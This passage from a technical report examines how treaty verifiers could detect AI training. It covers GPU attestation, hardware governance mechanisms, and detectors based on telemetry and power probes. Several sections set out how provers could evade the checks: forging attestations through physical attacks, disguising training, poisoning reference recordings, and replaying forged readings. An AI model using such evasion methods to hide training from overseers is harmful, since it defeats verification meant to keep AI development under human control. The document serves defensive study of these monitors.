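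Nvidia introduced a similar protected mode for its AI chips, or GPUs, with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The mode works only together with a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor (CPU). Nvidia has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the system from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. Attestation, the procedure by which the GPU proves what it is, has five steps:

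1. In the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Software on the server cannot read the secret key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware. It then combines its secret with hashes of the firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key.
3. A program in the protected virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates. The chip's identity key vouches for the attestation key, and Nvidia vouches for the identity key through a series of certificates that ends in its root certificate. The program uses its own copy of the root certificate and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the others.
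4. The program sends the GPU a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The GPU replies with a report signed with the attestation key. It contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a setting.
5. The program downloads the correct hashes from Nvidia and compares them with the report. If they all match, the user can release the GPU for work.

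The GPU and the virtual machine also establish a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The data they exchange pass through memory that the hypervisor can read, but are encrypted. The CPU signs a separate report containing a hash of the software the virtual machine started with. An outside verifier needs both reports, because the GPU's covers only the GPU.

Gu and colleagues found that the system encrypts the content of commands to the GPU but leaves some of the accompanying information readable. Someone who controls the server could alter that information to reorder, repeat or drop commands. A cloud customer would worry about the leak, but a treaty verifier would worry more about the tampering, since the server's owner already knows its own secrets and has a motive to falsify the record.

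### From Hopper to Blackwell

The H100 encrypts its connection to the CPU but must keep data unencrypted in its own memory, behind access controls. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but tested one at a time, because the chip's protected mode could not span several GPUs. That is a serious limitation for training, which can take thousands of chips.

Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts NVLink, the fast links between the GPUs in a server. Asad and Grunseid (2026), of the company Confidential.ai, say in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that data is also encrypted in the GPU's memory, but memory is not among the encrypted boundaries whose overhead they measured. They ran the same jobs on the same server with the protected mode on and off. For the older generation, *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) compares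 a protected H200 with an unprotected one.

| Job | Chips | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, Llama model with 8 billion parameters (Schambach and colleagues) | One H200 (Hopper) | 35–63% less output |
| Inference, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | One B200 (Blackwell) | 34–39% less output |
| Inference, tuned software (Asad and Grunseid) | One to eight B200s | Up to about 3% less output |
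| Training, dense model with 41 billion parameters, 16-bit (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | 13% more time |
| The same, 8-bit (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | 24% more time |
| Training, mixture of experts with about 43 billion parameters (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | 11% more time |

Protection slows communication but not the GPU's arithmetic. Each task that the CPU sends to the GPU takes about 12 extra microseconds because the command is encrypted, and generating text can involve nearly 200 such tasks per step. In a simulation by Asad and Grunseid, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled the tasks into one. Most of the high overhead in inference is therefore avoidable. In training, the extra time comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and better software can't remove it.

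If the training figures for 16-bit numbers and mixtures of experts held for the earlier example of five million chip-hours, protection would add 550,000 to 650,000 chip-hours. But those figures come from a single server, and the example needs 5,000 chips, or 625 such servers. The protected mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data for another server must pass through both CPUs. In one test, the encrypted path from CPU to GPU carried 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6. A new standard for connecting devices to protected virtual machines could allow direct transfers, but the hardware and drivers in the test did not support it yet. Until someone measures training across many protected servers, 11% to 13% is a lower estimate of the added chip-hours for a frontier run.

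### What a report shows and what a ban needs

Two valid reports show that genuine chips started in protected mode with particular software. To enforce a ban on training, the verifier also has to know what that software computed and what every other chip was doing.

General-purpose AI software can train a model or run one, and its hash is the same in both cases. Even for a single-purpose program, the hash describes the state at the start, and the program's behaviour may depend on settings that the hash leaves out. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers this perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, because the operator can change what the software does without breaking any cryptography. Designers can prevent this by including the settings in the measured image and having the first program that starts enforce them.

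To learn what a program does from its hash, the verifier needs an auditor to examine the source code and confirm that it produces exactly the software with that hash. A developer whose training code is a trade secret would then have to show it to the auditor, and attestation was supposed to avoid that disclosure.

Ensuring that attestation covers everything the chips run is the harder problem. The owner can show the verifier one protected virtual machine and start a second one that never reports. In Gloria Z's example, the owner of a site with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, diverts 1% of the capacity. In about 116 days, the diverted chips would reach 10^24 operations, the stricter limit in a treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

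The owner can also turn the protected mode off and restart the GPU. A chip outside the mode sends no report, and the verifier will notice only if it has a complete list of chips and expects a report from each. Each report also describes the chip only at the moment it is made, so the verifier would need something that covers the time between reports, such as a tamper-proof counter of the chip's total work. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's attestation report lists firmware and settings, not past work.

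### Attesting to a training run

For a declared run, software inside the TEE can supply much of the information that the chip's own report lacks. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that attests to properties of language models, such as which data and settings produced a model. They tested it on a server with Intel's TDX and one H100.

A measuring program runs inside the protected virtual machine. Before training, it hashes the model's architecture, the settings and the tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens). During training it hashes the data as the run uses it, and afterwards it hashes the finished model. The CPU then signs these hashes together with the hash of the virtual machine's software and a fresh challenge. The evidence also includes the GPU's report. The verifier learns that a known program turned one set of inputs into one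 model, without seeing the inputs or the model.

Large datasets cause a difficulty because they do not fit into protected memory. They stay on an ordinary disk, where the owner could swap a document after the program has hashed it. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record at the moment the training software reads it. Training usually reads records in random order, so they need a combined hash that does not depend on the order. They get one by multiplying:

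H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(d_n, n),

keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. Here d₁ is the first record, and the number beside it is its position in the dataset, which lets the verifier detect records that have traded places. With a prime of 101 and three records that hash to 7, 12 and 30, the product is 2,520 and the remainder is 96, whatever the order. If the owner replaces the second record with one that hashes to 13, the remainder changes to 3. The real system uses a prime with 2,048 bits.

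The test run trained the small language model GPT-2 for almost seven hours. The measurements added 0.014% to the time when the dataset fitted into protected memory and 5.61% when it stayed on disk. Both figures are relative to a run already inside the TEE, so they exclude the time added by the protected mode itself.

The overhead should shrink for larger models, because hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds regardless of how long the model spends on it. Hashing the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example, in records of 1,024 tokens, would take about 10,000 hours of processor time, which is small compared with five million chip-hours.

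Attestation is much faster than zero-knowledge proofs, but it requires the verifier to trust Intel and Nvidia. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters on about 52,000 examples in under four and a half hours, and the measurements made up between 0.2% and 1.4% of the cost. At the speed of VeriLoRA, described earlier, zero-knowledge proofs for 50,000 examples with a somewhat larger model would take 465 chip-days.

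Attestations can also form a chain. If one covers the original training and the next covers fine-tuning, the verifier can trace the final model back to its start. If every model must have a complete chain, this would expose a prover that splits one long run into several short ones.

Checking a rule about training data takes a further step, because the hash of a private dataset does not reveal its content. The two sides could agree on a program that examines the data inside the TEE and signs the result. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested a simple program of this kind, which calculates the distribution of an attribute such as word length. A compute limit would require an attestation of the total number of operations. They did not define one, but their system accepts additional measuring programs.

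They also leave training on many machines for future work, though a frontier run would use hundreds. Each machine could hash its own share of the data, and the results could be combined by multiplication, but the verifier would need a way to deal with machines that lie. The method is at the second stage of maturity, a laboratory demonstration.

### When the owner is the suspect

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers forged attestations on current hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protected virtual machines, cites two papers on physical attacks against such systems.

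This risk is manageable in ordinary cloud use. The customer mainly fears hackers and dishonest employees, and the cloud company has its own reasons to keep both away from the machines, with cameras and locked cages. Under a treaty, however, the suspect owns the building and can take chips to a laboratory, destroying as many as it needs to perfect an attack. Cankaya points out that a state could practise in secret on copies of the verification equipment and then use only the attacks that work reliably.

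Forging a report also takes less than stealing a cloud customer's data, which requires breaking into the machine that holds it. An owner that extracts a chip's attestation key can sign a report about software that never ran, even while the chip is switched off. The verifier can limit the damage by demanding a separate report from every chip on its list, so that one stolen key can't be used to sign for a whole data centre. Nvidia can revoke a certificate, but only after someone discovers the theft.

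The vendors say their products are not meant to stop such attacks. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model covers an attacker who controls the server's software, installs other firmware or pulls the GPU out of its slot. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, which are difficult and likely to ruin the chip. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude devices that tap the connection between processor and memory.

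Asad and Grunseid write that the technology provides the missing protection against people with physical access, though they measured only its speed. The vendors' exclusion of attackers with physical access is reasonable for a cloud company, but a treaty verifier has to assume such attackers and would therefore need guards, cameras or inspections around the chips. Cankaya expects physical monitoring to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

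Cloud companies already routinely offer GPU attestation to protect their customers' data, but its use as evidence against the owner of the chips is still confined to the laboratory.

### What the reports give away

The verifier receives hashes instead of code and data, but hashes can still leak information. A hash that appears in two reports shows that the developer reused a dataset or model, and a new hash reveals an update. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash the training settings without adding a secret random number, so if the settings are in a standard format with few unknowns, a verifier could find them by hashing guesses and comparing the results.

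Each GPU's certificate identifies it uniquely, so a verifier that collects reports from every chip can count the chips and recognise any that turn up at another site. An inventory needs this information, but a state might prefer to hide it, particularly for military data centres. Nvidia also gets some information, because the standard procedure queries its server about the certificates at every check.

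Relying on the vendor is a greater concern than any of these leaks. Nvidia creates the secret keys, certifies them and publishes the list of correct hashes. Gloria Z notes that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify one, could in principle produce valid reports for a chip that does not exist, and she calls this the biggest unsolved question. One possible remedy is to derive each key from tiny physical irregularities in the chip, so that the manufacturer does not have to install it.

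### Building the checks into the chip

Chipmakers could design hardware for verification instead of adapting a product meant for cloud privacy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews four possibilities, based on an August 2024 workshop.

| Mechanism | What the chip would do | What the verifier would learn | How a prover might evade it |
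|---|---|---|---|
| Signed meters | Count operations or clock cycles and sign the totals | How much each chip has computed | Tamper with the meter |
| Cluster limits | Exchange data only with approved chips | How many chips can train together | Use a few altered chips as a bridge between clusters |
| Location checks | Answer timed messages from servers in known places | Roughly where each chip is | Copy the chip's key to another chip |
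| Licences | Stop or slow down when a signed allowance runs out | How much work the operator has asked to do | Tamper with the meter or the brake |

Signed meters address the coverage problem most directly. If the declared jobs account for 900 hours of a chip's time and its meter shows 1,000, the verifier can ask about the other 100. The verifier still has to check that the declared jobs were real and needed that much time. If the readings leaked, competitors could see how busy every chip had been.

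Cluster limits would keep a prover from joining small permitted clusters into a large one. In one version, the factory fixes which chips can communicate at high speed. In another, each chip has a cryptographic identity and a limit on its number of partners that only the regulator can raise. However, clusters training the same model can work separately and exchange only averaged gradients, so a few altered chips could carry the traffic for thousands of others. These limits will become less useful as methods for training over slow connections improve.

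Location checks rely on the speed of light. If a chip answers a message within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server that sent it. Internet traffic travels more slowly and less directly than this limit assumes, so estimates based on typical delays give a smaller range. However, an operator with a private line could falsify those estimates. Measurements from several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's position. These checks would help a verifier confirm that listed chips have not moved to a hidden site.

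A licence is a signed message that allows one chip to do a set amount of work. It carries the chip's identity and a serial number, which prevents the operator from using it twice. If each licence covered 100 hours, each of the 5,000 chips in the earlier example would need about ten for its six-week run, and the regulator would receive some 50,000 requests. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions of its processors. For AI chips, the scheme would let the regulator shut down a data centre by refusing to renew its licences.

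Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more general design for the British research funding agency ARIA. Each AI chip would sit with a small separate computer, the guarantee processor, inside a secure enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The guarantee processor would run rules written in software, so governments could change them without replacing the chips.

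In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider building the parts for these guarantees into new chips, adding them to existing ones, or changing only the firmware or software. In one design, the guarantee processor acts as an interlock on data going into and out of the AI chip. This design could repurpose the network interface controller, which connects the machine to the network. The processors could also use encryption to control which chips form a cluster.

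Under a compute limit, for example, the guarantee processors could count the operations used on a model and either report the total or halt the run at the limit. Shavit's firmware snapshots, by contrast, only leave evidence for a later inspection. A device that can halt a run leaves less work for inspectors, but diplomats would also have to agree on who may change its rules.

None of these mechanisms will be available soon. O'Gara and colleagues expect those that require major chip redesigns to take several years to reach production, and favour methods that also work with existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. Meanwhile, factories are producing more and more chips without the new features, and a treaty would have to register and monitor those chips some other way. Signed meters, cluster limits and flexible guarantees for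 AI chips are still only designs. So are location checks and licences, although versions of both exist for other devices.

### Could rivals trust the same chip?

Cankaya advises researchers to put far less effort into developing AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. To trust a chip, a state would have to confirm that the chip has no hidden flaws, and there is no accepted way to do so. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip just by changing the distribution of dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. This adds no components, leaves the layout unchanged and is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

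His second argument is that specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He also doubts that commercial vendors can resist foreign intelligence services, let alone their own governments.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) are more hopeful in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They agree that existing commercial designs would probably not be secure enough, but suggest starting from open-source security chips or developing a new design together. Slipping in a weakness is much harder if every participant has to justify each design choice to the others. Gloria Z notes that open designs have already reached commercial products such as Chromebook laptops.

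Even if a chip's design is sound, the factory could sabotage it during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose stationing observers from each bloc in the factories and having experts take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If 1,000 devices were sabotaged, the chance of examining at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. For the 5,000 chips in the earlier example it would be over 99%, but for ten chips only 1%. That may be enough to enforce a ban on large training runs, but not to stop a state from smuggling out a model, which may take only one compromised device. Examining a sabotaged device also helps only if the experts recognise the sabotage, which the dopant attack makes doubtful.

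Aarne and Petrie's strongest answer to Cankaya is redundancy. Every device could contain two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and lock itself if their outputs differ. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor, but both would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. For the enclosure, Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several made by different blocs. They expect redundancy to raise the cost somewhat, but think an increase from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price would be tolerable.

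This narrows the disagreement to how much hardware the two sides must share. Cankaya would also let each side use its own processors and share only simple optical parts that both can inspect. A comparison circuit might be simple enough to pass his test, but a self-attesting Nvidia GPU is not.

Whether chip attestation is acceptable depends on who is inspecting whom. An American regulator inspecting an American company can probably accept Nvidia's signature, as long as it also guards against physical tampering. A Chinese inspector checking the same company would be relying on Nvidia, which is subject to American law. A Chinese operator under American inspection would have to worry that a flaw in the licensing mechanism could let the US government switch off its chips. Chip attestation is therefore more likely to be useful first in domestic regulation than between rival states.

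## Can signals from a single chip tell training from inference?

A verifier that doesn't trust a chip's signed reports can instead measure its power draw, temperature and memory use, which differ between training and inference. If the differences are clear enough, the verifier could recognise training without seeing the weights, code or data. In 2026, three research groups tested this on real chips and tried to hide training from their own detectors.

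### The physical trace of training

A typical layer of a language model needs one large matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one to compute the gradients of the layer's weights and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. In *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning*, Braga, Kemme and colleagues (2026) timed the training of six language models with up to eight billion parameters on four A100 chips. The forward pass took 29% to 34% of each training step and the backward pass 58% to 65%. Updating the weights and synchronising the chips took 3% to 11%.

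Training needs about three times as much computation per token as inference. Rahman and Tajdari argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a prover can shift the extra energy this takes around but can't avoid it without giving up the weight updates. But a power reading does not show how many tokens the chip processed. A chip running inference on three times as many tokens as a training chip may draw just as much power.

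The optimiser step is short but more distinctive, because it moves a lot of data and does very little arithmetic. For each parameter, the chip reads and writes the weight, its gradient and two running averages. *FORGE* (Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) puts this at 16 bytes per parameter for roughly a dozen arithmetic operations. For a model with eight billion parameters, the chip therefore has to move 128 gigabytes, which takes at least 30 milliseconds at the top memory speed the paper reports for an H200. The arithmetic alone would take about 5 milliseconds even on an older A100. The chip spends most of the step waiting for data, so its power draw drops briefly.

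Training repeats the same phases in a regular cycle. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the power of 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs about ten times a second. In training, one or more rounds of forward and backward passes came before each optimiser step. At longer intervals, the software saved a checkpoint, and power fell sharply because computation had largely stopped.

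During inference, a chip first reads all the tokens of a prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic and power. It then generates the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the weights from memory again for each token, so it draws less power. Wang and colleagues found that this pattern also repeats under a steady load of requests, so a regular cycle does not prove that a chip is training.

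The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic is also not enough to tell training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 configurations of inference and similar work on an H100, and 35% of them fell within the range typical of training. Reading prompts was especially close to training. A detector therefore has to track how the load changes over time.

### Nine readings a second

A standard software library provides readings of an Nvidia chip's condition. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these readings once a second: power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the processor and memory were, and the data flowing to and from the rest of the computer. Collecting them does not slow the chip, and they contain no code or training data.

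The power readings are crude. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), Nvidia's built-in power value refreshes only about ten times a second. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the sensors on the A100 and H100 measure power during only 25% of the running time. A system that takes one reading per second cannot reliably detect a 30-millisecond optimiser step, so it has to rely on longer patterns.

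Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. For each 30-second window, their software calculated 166 features, such as the average power and how strongly the pattern repeated. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, then classified the window.

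The detector correctly classified 98.2% of windows from runs that were not used to build it. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. It performed almost as well with five-second windows.

The detector also worked on unfamiliar hardware if it was built from recordings of enough different chips. When Rahman and Tajdari used recordings of eight GPU models and tested the detector on the ninth, accuracy stayed above 99%. A detector built from a single consumer chip often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

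### Why most flags could be wrong

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% can produce many wrong accusations if training is rare. If a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are training, and the detector gives one verdict per job, it would wrongly flag about 30 of the other 990 jobs as training.

| Jobs | Flagged as training | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 training jobs | About 10 | About 0 |
| 990 other jobs | About 30 | About 960 |

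About 30 of the 40 flags are false. In the study, 97% of flags were correct, but 62% of its runs were training.

The example treats the study's rates as rates per job, although Rahman and Tajdari measured them per 30-second window. An hour-long job has 120 windows, so if the errors were independent, an honest job would have a 98% chance of at least one false flag. The verifier could require flags in most of the windows, which would prevent nearly all false alarms from independent errors. But the errors are unlikely to be entirely independent, because an inference job that resembles training in one window may well resemble it in the next. The false-alarm rate per job is therefore still unknown.

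A flag is better treated as a reason to ask for more evidence, such as a training transcript, than as proof of a violation. A second, independent check with the same error rates would leave about ten true flags and one false one.

### A probe on the power cable

An external probe can take readings far more often than the chip's own sensors. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cable of one H200 and sampled the coil's signal about ten million times a second. The coil picks up the magnetic field around the cable, which varies with the current.

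The researchers made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training. The detector sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even though its own training data included no recordings of the tested models. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

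The optimiser step was the clearest sign of training. Most of the useful information was in slow changes in the current, so accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp used only one sample in 256. A verifier might therefore be able to use a slower and cheaper instrument.

The test was easier than real monitoring in one respect, because every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser step. The inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, which is the part of inference that looks most like training. A detector for a working data centre would also have to handle the generation of text.

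### When the prover disguises training

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested four. The table gives the range of detection rates across the disguises.

| What the detector had learned from | Built-in readings | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised work only | 0–100% | 30–100% |
| Other disguises, but not the one tested | 43–100% | 48–100% |
| The tested disguise as well | 100% | 86–100% |

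The bottom row is a harder test for the current probe, because Gargiulo and Kulp used models that the detector had not seen.

A detector trained only on honest work can thus fail completely, and adding examples of disguises to its training data helps greatly. With the built-in readings, detection of unfamiliar disguises averaged 92%, but it stayed below 90% for five of the 20 families of disguise. Training on several chips was much harder to hide. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of it on servers with up to eight chips, partly because chips that train together exchange data in recognisable patterns. This is encouraging for detecting frontier training, which needs thousands of chips, but they did not test more than one server at a time.

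With the current probe, only one disguise remained hard to detect after the detector was trained on the others. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule based on the brief drop in power during an optimiser step, which raised detection of this disguise from 48–88% to 98–100%. They set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on their own recordings of honest work, but it could add some on other workloads.

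Disguises also slow training down. In the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown, the prover lost 28% to 69% of its training throughput. If the same losses applied to the earlier example of 5,000 chips running for six weeks, the run would take 8 to 20 weeks and use 7 to 16 million chip-hours instead of 5 million.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that such evasion costs too much to be worthwhile at frontier scale. That is plausible for a company, but less so for a state that badly wants a forbidden model. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a reply to their study on the forum LessWrong, points out that an actor with motives other than money can pay the extra cost and wait.

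The reply also questions how Rahman and Tajdari treat a prover that knows how the detector works. They call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the detector from the regulator. But rival states would probably insist on inspecting any detector used against them, so under a treaty the prover would normally have this knowledge. The relevant detection rates for single-chip training under an unfamiliar disguise are therefore the 43% to 87% that Rahman and Tajdari measured when the prover knew how the detector worked. The reply suggests publishing the method but keeping the measurement times secret.

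Even a 43% detection rate could be enough over a run of several weeks, because the verifier gets many chances to detect the training. But a disguise that evades detection in one window may also evade it in the next. The verifier also cannot act on every isolated flag without accusing honest provers.

### Checking against a declaration

The verifier could instead learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Scher and Thiergart propose recording the chip activity of each approved workload, such as inference with a particular Llama model on a cluster of 128 H100s. The prover would later have to show that its chips' activity matched one of these recordings. To hide training, the prover would have to make it look like the work it declared, which is harder than avoiding the usual signs of training.

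Kimpson tested this idea with a current probe on one H200. The detector learned only from recordings of declared work: reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. It scored each five-second window by its difference from those recordings and raised an alarm if three of five successive windows looked unusual.

On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 scored episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. The detector caught all of them, though for 47 an alarm was already active when the training started. The rest triggered a new alarm after a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

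The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran declared inference for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms during that inference, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce about 1,100 an hour in a data centre with 10,000 chips. The verifier would need a way to combine signals from many chips before sending inspectors.

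An alarm from this detector means the work was undeclared, but not necessarily that it was training. The alarm was on almost constantly while the chip did undeclared non-AI work. The detector also flagged a training run in which Kimpson discarded every weight update, so the model learned nothing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

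This suits a treaty that requires provers to declare everything, but the verifier needs recordings of every kind of declared workload. Kimpson used a single model with 168 million parameters, and a company that serves many models would have to declare much more.

A reference recording can also represent declared training. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a detector that learned only from power readings taken while Llama models were being trained. It classified the training of Qwen models as similar, and inference and the training of an image-recognition network as clearly different. Such a detector could help confirm that a declared training run was what the prover claimed, but detecting hidden training would still require checking all the other work.

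### A faulty reference

The verifier has to make the reference recording on the prover's chip, while the prover controls what the chip does. If the recording leaves out a type of declared work, the detector raises constant alarms whenever that work runs. In one of Kimpson's tests, a detector whose reference recording included no idle time signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. These alarms are inconvenient, but they let the verifier see that something is wrong.

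The detector can also miss training without any warning. If the prover secretly trains during the recording that the detector learns from, the detector may learn to accept training as normal. The recordings used to set the alarm threshold can push it too high if they contain work that the detector has not learned to recognise. In one such test, the detector missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms, so a verifier would have had no reason to doubt it.

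The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and make sure that no training takes place during it. It should also run known training on the chip from time to time to check that the alarm still works. This training has to be disguised in the ways the verifier is worried about, because Kimpson found that a badly set detector could recognise ordinary training but miss a disguised run.

The reference recordings should also cover several days. With about four minutes of recording from one day, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. With recordings from several sessions, it flagged 0.6% of inference on the test day.

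Detectors built to recognise training do not remove the need to know the declared work. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors from their published recordings and applied them to his own recordings. The version built with examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which training and inference shared the chip as separate processes, but labelled all the declared prompt reading as training. The version built without those examples wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading but completely missed one of the three runs. A similar detector built from recordings of Kimpson's own chip did nearly as well as the check against declared work.

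### Who controls the sensor

The built-in readings reach the verifier through software that the prover controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress these readings, and that current GPUs have no tamper-evident way to record their use. A prover could replay old readings from an inference job while training a model.

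A cloud company monitoring its customers can avoid this problem if the customers do not control the underlying system. If the prover owns the chips, the readings need protection. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements: a tamper-resistant way to read the values, a signature from the hardware, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Meeting them takes the kind of trusted hardware discussed in the previous section.

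Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted readings. In their design, the verifier sends the chip small computing tasks at random times and measures how long it takes to answer. A chip that is busy with other work takes longer, so delays may reveal hidden activity. The delays do not directly show whether that activity is training, and Monfared and colleagues present their results as indicators rather than proof.

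An external probe bypasses the prover's software but needs physical access. The verifier would have to install it, protect it from tampering and probably keep inspectors on site. Gargiulo and Kulp monitored a single chip with one probe, as did Kimpson, whose probe missed the current that reached the chip through its slot on the circuit board. Nobody has shown that a probe can monitor several chips at once.

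External measurements can still make built-in readings more useful. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power reported by a desktop computer's chip with readings from a smart plug at the wall. The rest of the computer used about 70 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts with some of the disguises, because they kept the main processor busy. The chip's own readings did not show this extra power use.

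Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a follow-up project that would combine current measurements with heat, sound and magnetic sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* examines whether a meter for the whole building could replace probes on individual chips. More sensitive instruments may also reveal more about the prover's models and users, which affects who should be allowed to hold the recordings.

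### From one chip to a data centre

All of these detectors identify what kind of work a chip did, but not how much. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computation a chip could have done. A verifier that enforces a compute limit would need another way to count operations.

The detectors also work only if the chip does the part of training that leaves a trace. In reinforcement learning, they would have to detect the chips that update the weights, because chips that only generate rollouts look like chips doing inference.

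The evidence comes from a narrow range of equipment. Rahman and Tajdari trained models with up to 70 billion parameters but used no more than eight chips, all from Nvidia. The two studies that used current probes each tested a single H200. None of the groups tested custom low-level software, other manufacturers' chips or a frontier-scale run.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated workload classification as ready for use with cooperative operators, and as needing further engineering but no fundamental research for use against operators who try to evade it. The later experiments support the first rating for ordinary workloads on familiar hardware. The second rating looks optimistic as long as the prover can forge the built-in readings.

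By December 2026, recognising training from a single chip's signals had reached the second stage of maturity, laboratory demonstration. A trial on a working cluster would need labelled recordings of real workloads. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer for technical* proposes collecting these recordings from publicly funded clusters such as Alps in Switzerland, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and trains the open language model Apertus. Participation would be voluntary, so the data would come from operators nobody suspects of cheating, but researchers could at least use it to measure how often a detector raises false alarms during normal operation.

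## Can a power meter on the building detect training?

A single meter on the cable that feeds the building would be far easier to install and guard than probes on every chip, which would require thousands of instruments inside the prover's machines. The meter measures only total power, including that of everything else running in the building. A large training run can still show in that total because thousands of chips change their power draw at the same moment.

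### Chips in step

Chips that train one model together must combine their gradients at every step, and none can start the next step until all have finished. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports that a chip draws close to its maximum power while it computes and can drop close to idle while it communicates. The cycle often takes about a second but can take tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job.

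If 100,000 chips each cut their power draw by 300 watts at the same time, the building's draw falls by 30 megawatts. The power draw of chips answering customers' requests also fluctuates, but mostly independently, so the changes tend to cancel out. The combined swing of 100,000 independent chips is about 316 times that of one chip (the square root of 100,000), compared with 100,000 times for synchronised chips. The Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) notes that inference does not create similar electrical patterns.

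### Why grid engineers already measure it

A power grid has natural frequencies, and a load that pulses at one of them can make the oscillation grow. According to Choukse and colleagues, long transmission lines respond to pulses below 1 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second), neighbouring generators to pulses at about 1 to 2.5 Hz, and turbine shafts to pulses from about 7 Hz. They recorded a production training job that pulsed mainly between 0.2 and 3 Hz. In 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida set off oscillations with a swing of about 200 megawatts, which stopped only when the unit went offline. A large training job could produce a bigger swing.

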